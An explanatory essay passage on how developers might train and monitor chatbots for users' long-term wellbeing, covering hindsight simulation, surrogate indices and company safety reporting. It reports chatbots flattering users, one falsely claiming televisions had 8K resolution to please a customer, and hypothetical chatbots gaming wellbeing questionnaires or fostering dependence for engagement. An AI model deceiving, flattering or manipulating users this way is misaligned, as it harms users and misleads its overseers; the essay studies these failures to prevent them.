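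Until simulations pass such tests, they are more useful for studying chatbots than for studying people, as Min and colleagues also argue. A developer can use them to discover that a new version praises fasting or fails to follow up after a crisis, and fix it before release. Even crude simulated users might have exposed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

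## Using later outcomes to train and monitor chatbots

A developer that knew how real users were doing a month after their conversations could train a chatbot on that information, or at least check whether a new version was leaving users worse off. Training is harder because the developer has to work out what a user's later outcome implies about each reply.

### Tracing a bad month to one reply

Suppose the woman with the silent friend gets 200 replies in a month, and her PHQ-9 score rises from 8 to 11. The simplest solution to the credit-assignment problem would be to penalise all 200 replies equally, including harmless ones, such as a soup recipe, and helpful ones, such as the reply that persuaded her to go to bed. Over many users these mistakes average out, because harmful replies are more common in months when scores rise.

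Estimating a reply style's average effect from later outcomes takes many users. Suppose that a month of one style leaves people 0.06 SD worse off than a month of another. A trial that randomly assigns each person one style for the whole month needs about 8,800 people. If the trial instead randomizes the style of each reply, almost everyone gets roughly 100 replies in each style. The mix then varies so little from person to person that the trial needs 200 times as many people, about 1.8 million. This assumes that every reply matters equally and that the effects add up. Even then, the developer would learn only the average effect of a style, not the effect of a particular reply on a particular user.

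Developers can also use old conversations to estimate how a new chatbot would have done. This method, called offline policy evaluation, gives extra weight to the logged replies that the new chatbot would have chosen. If the old chatbot searched the web in a quarter of its replies and the new one always would, each logged search counts four times. The method works much less well for long conversations. If the old chatbot picked one of two styles at random for each reply, only about one in a million 20-reply conversations would use the first style throughout.

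In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied the method to 280 rated replies from a health coach used by seven students. Always using a tool, such as web search, scored best on average on a combined measure of satisfaction and successful tool use. But it appeared to harm people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. With seven students, this only illustrates how an approach can score well on average while harming a subgroup. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to have measured long-term value.

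A value model offers a way to give feedback sooner. It predicts the final outcome from the conversation so far, and each reply gets credit or blame for the change in the prediction. If the woman's predicted PHQ-9 score is 8.0 before a reply and 8.3 after it, the reply gets a penalty of 0.3. Over the month, the intermediate predictions cancel out:

(8.3 − 8.0) + (8.1 − 8.3) + … + (11 − 10.6) = 11 − 8.0 = 3

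The last figure, 11, is her actual score, so the penalties add up to the right total even if the earlier predictions were poor, though poor predictions would assign them to the wrong replies. Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique, a form of potential-based reward shaping, helps with credit assignment but not with choosing which outcome to aim for.

### Rating a reply after seeing its consequences

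Hindsight feedback, given once the consequences are known, avoids some of this difficulty. Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, depends on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

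hindsight value = E[U], given what a separate world model predicts

*U* is the user's utility, a total of how well things go for them after the conversation, with later moments counting less. An ordinary rating reflects the foresight value, which a chatbot can raise by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. The world model is a language model that simulates what happens next. If the world model doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't change the facts used in the simulation by misleading the user. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging them.

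In the main test, a language model played a customer looking for a product:

1. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask.
2. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one. The researchers use these choices for preference training.

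For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made without step 3. They scored the actual benefit to the customer as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the actual benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none did.

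The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
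| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects, though the changes were small. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, a model that started at 0.685 scored 0.667 after hindsight training on shopping and 0.700 after ordinary training.

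Liang and colleagues also got good results for restaurant recommendations and course advice, but they didn't test emotional support. They trained small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on feedback from a larger Llama model. The consequences were also easy to simulate in their tasks because the right answer was in a table of product features. A world model would have to predict a week of someone's life to rate the reply about the silent friend.

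The method is also harder to justify for emotional support. A television's resolution is the same whatever the chatbot claims, so the world model doesn't need the conversation. But the woman's mood next week may depend on the conversation, so a world model without it could not predict the reply's effect. If the world model is given the reply, the chatbot can influence the prediction again, and training might favour replies that make simulated people recover.

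Simulated hindsight has one advantage over real hindsight in that it can show a rater what might follow each of two replies, though the comparison is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that developers wait to see how real conversations turn out, then train the chatbot to prefer the ones that left people with less regret or a clearer view of their situation. This method needs no simulator, and developers don't have to decide which reply deserved the credit. But Anderson and colleagues consider it the most expensive training signal they discuss, because someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

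### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

If three months is too long to wait, a developer could measure an earlier outcome that predicts the three-month result. Cancer researchers do this when they use tumour size to stand in for survival. A single surrogate outcome can miss much of a treatment's effect, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several.

Their method needs two sets of data. In a chatbot trial, researchers would know who got which chatbot and record early signs, *S*, such as mood and sleep after a week. They would also know people's characteristics before the trial, *X*. An older survey would contain the same information plus the later outcome, *Y*, such as wellbeing after three months, but wouldn't need to record which chatbot anyone used. The researchers use the older survey to learn how the early signs predict the later outcome:

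index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial. If chance decided who got which chatbot, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index:

effect = E[index | new chatbot] − E[index | old chatbot]

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to estimate the long-run effects closely. For employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on the full nine years of results.

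The method depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the new chatbot and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: once researchers know someone's early signs and starting characteristics, knowing which chatbot they used would not improve the prediction of the later outcome. This fails if the chatbot affects people in a way that the early signs miss.
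- Comparability: the early signs predict the later outcome in the same way in the survey and in the trial.

The two datasets cannot show whether these assumptions hold. Things can go wrong when a chatbot improves people's mood while making them more dependent on it. Suppose that, in the older survey, people whose mood after chatting was 1 SD better had wellbeing 0.3 SD higher three months later, while people who were 1 SD more dependent on the chatbot had wellbeing 0.5 SD lower. Mood and dependence were unrelated. Suppose also that a new chatbot raises both mood and dependence by 0.20 SD.

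| Early sign | Effect of the new chatbot | Weight from the older survey | Contribution to predicted wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood after chatting | +0.20 SD | +0.3 | +0.06 SD |
| Dependence | +0.20 SD | −0.5 | −0.10 SD |
| Both | | | −0.04 SD |

An index based on mood alone predicts an improvement of 0.06 SD. If the weights are right and nothing else matters, the real effect is a decline of 0.04 SD, so the developer would release a harmful chatbot believing it helped. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a product that increases use in the short term but drives users away in the long term.

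Measuring dependence doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Lonely people may be more likely to become dependent and to have low wellbeing later, whichever chatbot they use. If dependence itself lowers wellbeing by only 0.2 SD, and loneliness explains the rest of the link, the real effect is 0.06 − 0.04, an improvement of 0.02 SD. The fuller index would then get the sign wrong, even though mood alone would get it right. Statisticians are working on corrections for such hidden causes, including one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

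An index may also stop predicting later outcomes once a chatbot is trained to raise it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on online advertisements may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. Similarly, a chatbot trained to raise people's mood after a conversation could learn to do so in ways that bring none of the usual later benefits. An index is probably safer for comparing finished chatbots than for training them.

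Technology companies have long used short experiments to guess at long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months 95% of the time.

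The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its protections against low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from a chatbot could plausibly have the same effect, though nobody has run a two-year test.

These companies mostly wanted to predict business results such as daily use. Short-term use usually predicts long-term use, but this does not show that feeling better after a conversation predicts later wellbeing. The experts' finding that early measurements of an outcome are often among the best predictors of that outcome later is more useful to chatbot researchers. If the aim is better wellbeing in three months, asking users about their wellbeing after one week may work better than a complex index of clicks and message lengths.

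An index can still be worth building. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that choosing a marketing policy by its effect on revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy, but that after the first month, an index gave a good estimate of the effect on 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the test comparing the policy chosen using the index with one based on the true outcome had low statistical power.

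Ideally, developers would learn an index from experiments instead of surveys, which would reduce the problem with lonely users. They would need at least as many long experiments as the index has ingredients, all testing similar changes to the product. Chatbot researchers have only a handful of trials lasting about a month, each measuring different outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

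### What companies monitor and publish

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how many users show each problem and the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations.

| Area | Users showing possible signs in a week | Earlier GPT-5, acceptable replies | Updated GPT-5, acceptable replies |
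|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The test conversations are harder than ordinary ones, so users would not have seen failure rates this high. OpenAI also estimates that replies that don't meet its standards became 65% to 80% less common in actual use. It warns that because the signs are so rare, its estimates of how many users are affected could change substantially as its methods improve.

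"Acceptable" here means a reply complied with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a language model grades each reply on whether it contains anything the relevant policy disallows. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such tests don't address whether the reply helps or harms the user. The objection is fair, although a policy based on good clinical advice should prevent some harm.

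OpenAI has since begun to look beyond single replies. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on such tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the danger. A similar system might detect that the woman has asked about her friend on three evenings in a row.

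Anthropic also tests how its models respond to vulnerable users, and reports that Claude Opus 5 did about as well on user wellbeing as Claude Opus 4.8. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely corrected the problem by changing the standing instructions in its app, and said it was working on a training fix for later models.

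Google's *An update on our mental health work* mainly describes how Google designs Gemini to behave. Google trains the model to recognise when someone may be in acute distress and direct them to help. With minors, Gemini should not claim to be human, act as a companion or use language that simulates intimacy. Health Tech World's *Google quietly updates Gemini’s crisis response as lawsuits mount* adds that Google trains Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to gently distinguish a person's feelings from objective facts.

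All of these measures describe messages and replies. OpenAI's October 2025 report, the most detailed of the accounts, describes no follow-up of the users it counted. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have helped run studies that questioned volunteers over days or weeks, but those were separate research projects. Without follow-up, a drop in the number of users showing signs of emotional attachment after an update is hard to interpret. Users may have become less attached, or the most attached users may have moved to another company's chatbot.

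A large company could feasibly follow up with its users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If OpenAI invited one in a thousand of them to complete a questionnaire at the start and end of a month, and 1% agreed, about 9,000 people would take part. If they were randomly assigned to one of two versions of ChatGPT, this would be just enough people to detect a difference of 0.06 SD between the groups. However, the volunteers might not be typical users, and some would drop out.

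The obvious objection is privacy, since depression scores linked to private conversations are extremely sensitive. Anderson and colleagues accept this and recommend that companies collect as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a company needs to know which version each person used and how they answered the depression questions, but it doesn't need their conversations. It would need the conversations to predict which reply suits which person, so more personal forecasts would reduce privacy more.

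### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. The mode would be optional, and users could choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

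In this mode, the chatbot would also check for worrying patterns, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. On the woman's third evening, it might mention that she had asked the same question twice before and offer to switch roles. It would suggest outside help more firmly only if things got worse.

Developers could train a chatbot by scoring each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. For example, a reply might help someone tolerate uncertainty, consider another person's point of view or feel comforted without being told they are right. Raters could score these features immediately, without waiting for later outcomes. But researchers would first have to show that the features lead to better outcomes, and the evidence so far is mostly indirect.

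Nobody has yet tested such a mode. Because people would choose the mode for themselves, a company could test it by offering it to a random half of its users and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. If one in five people accepted, the difference between the groups would be a fifth as large as the mode's effect on those who used it, so the trial would need 25 times as many people as one in which everyone accepted.

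Few people may choose a coach, since just over half of the participants in one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose to keep the sycophantic chatbot. The people most drawn to reassurance may be the least likely to ask for a coach.

Some people would rather add reminders, warnings and better instructions than change training. Anderson and colleagues argue that these additions would keep working against a model still trained to please. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's changes to its instructions largely corrected the worse replies about self-harm, but Kirk and colleagues found that models following written instructions drifted a long way when users asked for a different style.

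Another objection is that a company would have to decide what counts as wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues define it broadly, to include how people feel, how well they function and how their lives go. They suggest measuring it with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But training requires a definite score for each outcome. Advice that helps someone leave an unhappy marriage might lower their satisfaction for a year, so it would be scored as a failure if satisfaction were measured after three months. The advice might also be good for the user and bad for their partner, which is why Anderson and colleagues want limits on harm to other people.

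Letting users set their own goals would avoid imposing the company's. This would work well for someone who wants to make more friends, but badly for someone with anorexia who wants to lose weight. If the company makes an exception for the user with anorexia, it is again relying on its own judgement of what is good for people.

The right to overrule the chatbot is meant to prevent paternalism, but it raises a related problem. The woman might choose the coach on a calm afternoon, then ask for plain reassurance at eleven at night. Giving in would make the mode fail when she most needs it, while refusing would put her earlier wish above her present one. She could decide in advance how hard the chatbot should be to overrule, much as people in the study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set limits on their own future phone use. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even an optional mode can steer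 people through its defaults and labels, and they want auditors to examine those too.

A chatbot trained on questionnaire scores could also learn to improve users' answers without improving their lives. Just before the survey arrives, it might tell users how much progress they have made. Developers could make this harder by sending the survey at unpredictable times and also measuring things that are less easily changed by persuasion, such as hours slept or days spent with friends.

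The most serious risk is that a company could use the same kind of forecasting against its users. A model that can predict how each reply will affect someone's wellbeing next month could probably also learn to predict how it will affect their use of the app. The company would only have to change *Y* from a wellbeing score to the number of days the person comes back. The chatbot would then learn to make people sad to leave if that sadness made them return more often. Online platforms already routinely predict future use, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the same problem may arise for changes to a chatbot's model or instructions.

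Anderson and colleagues would require companies to disclose whether each mode aims for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. A company might be tempted to misdescribe its aims, so auditors would also need to test the chatbot's behaviour. The company could reduce this temptation by using forecasts only to compare versions before release, and never giving the live chatbot a prediction of how a particular user will feel. This would lose most of the benefit of tailoring replies to individuals, but no one has yet shown that models can do this well.
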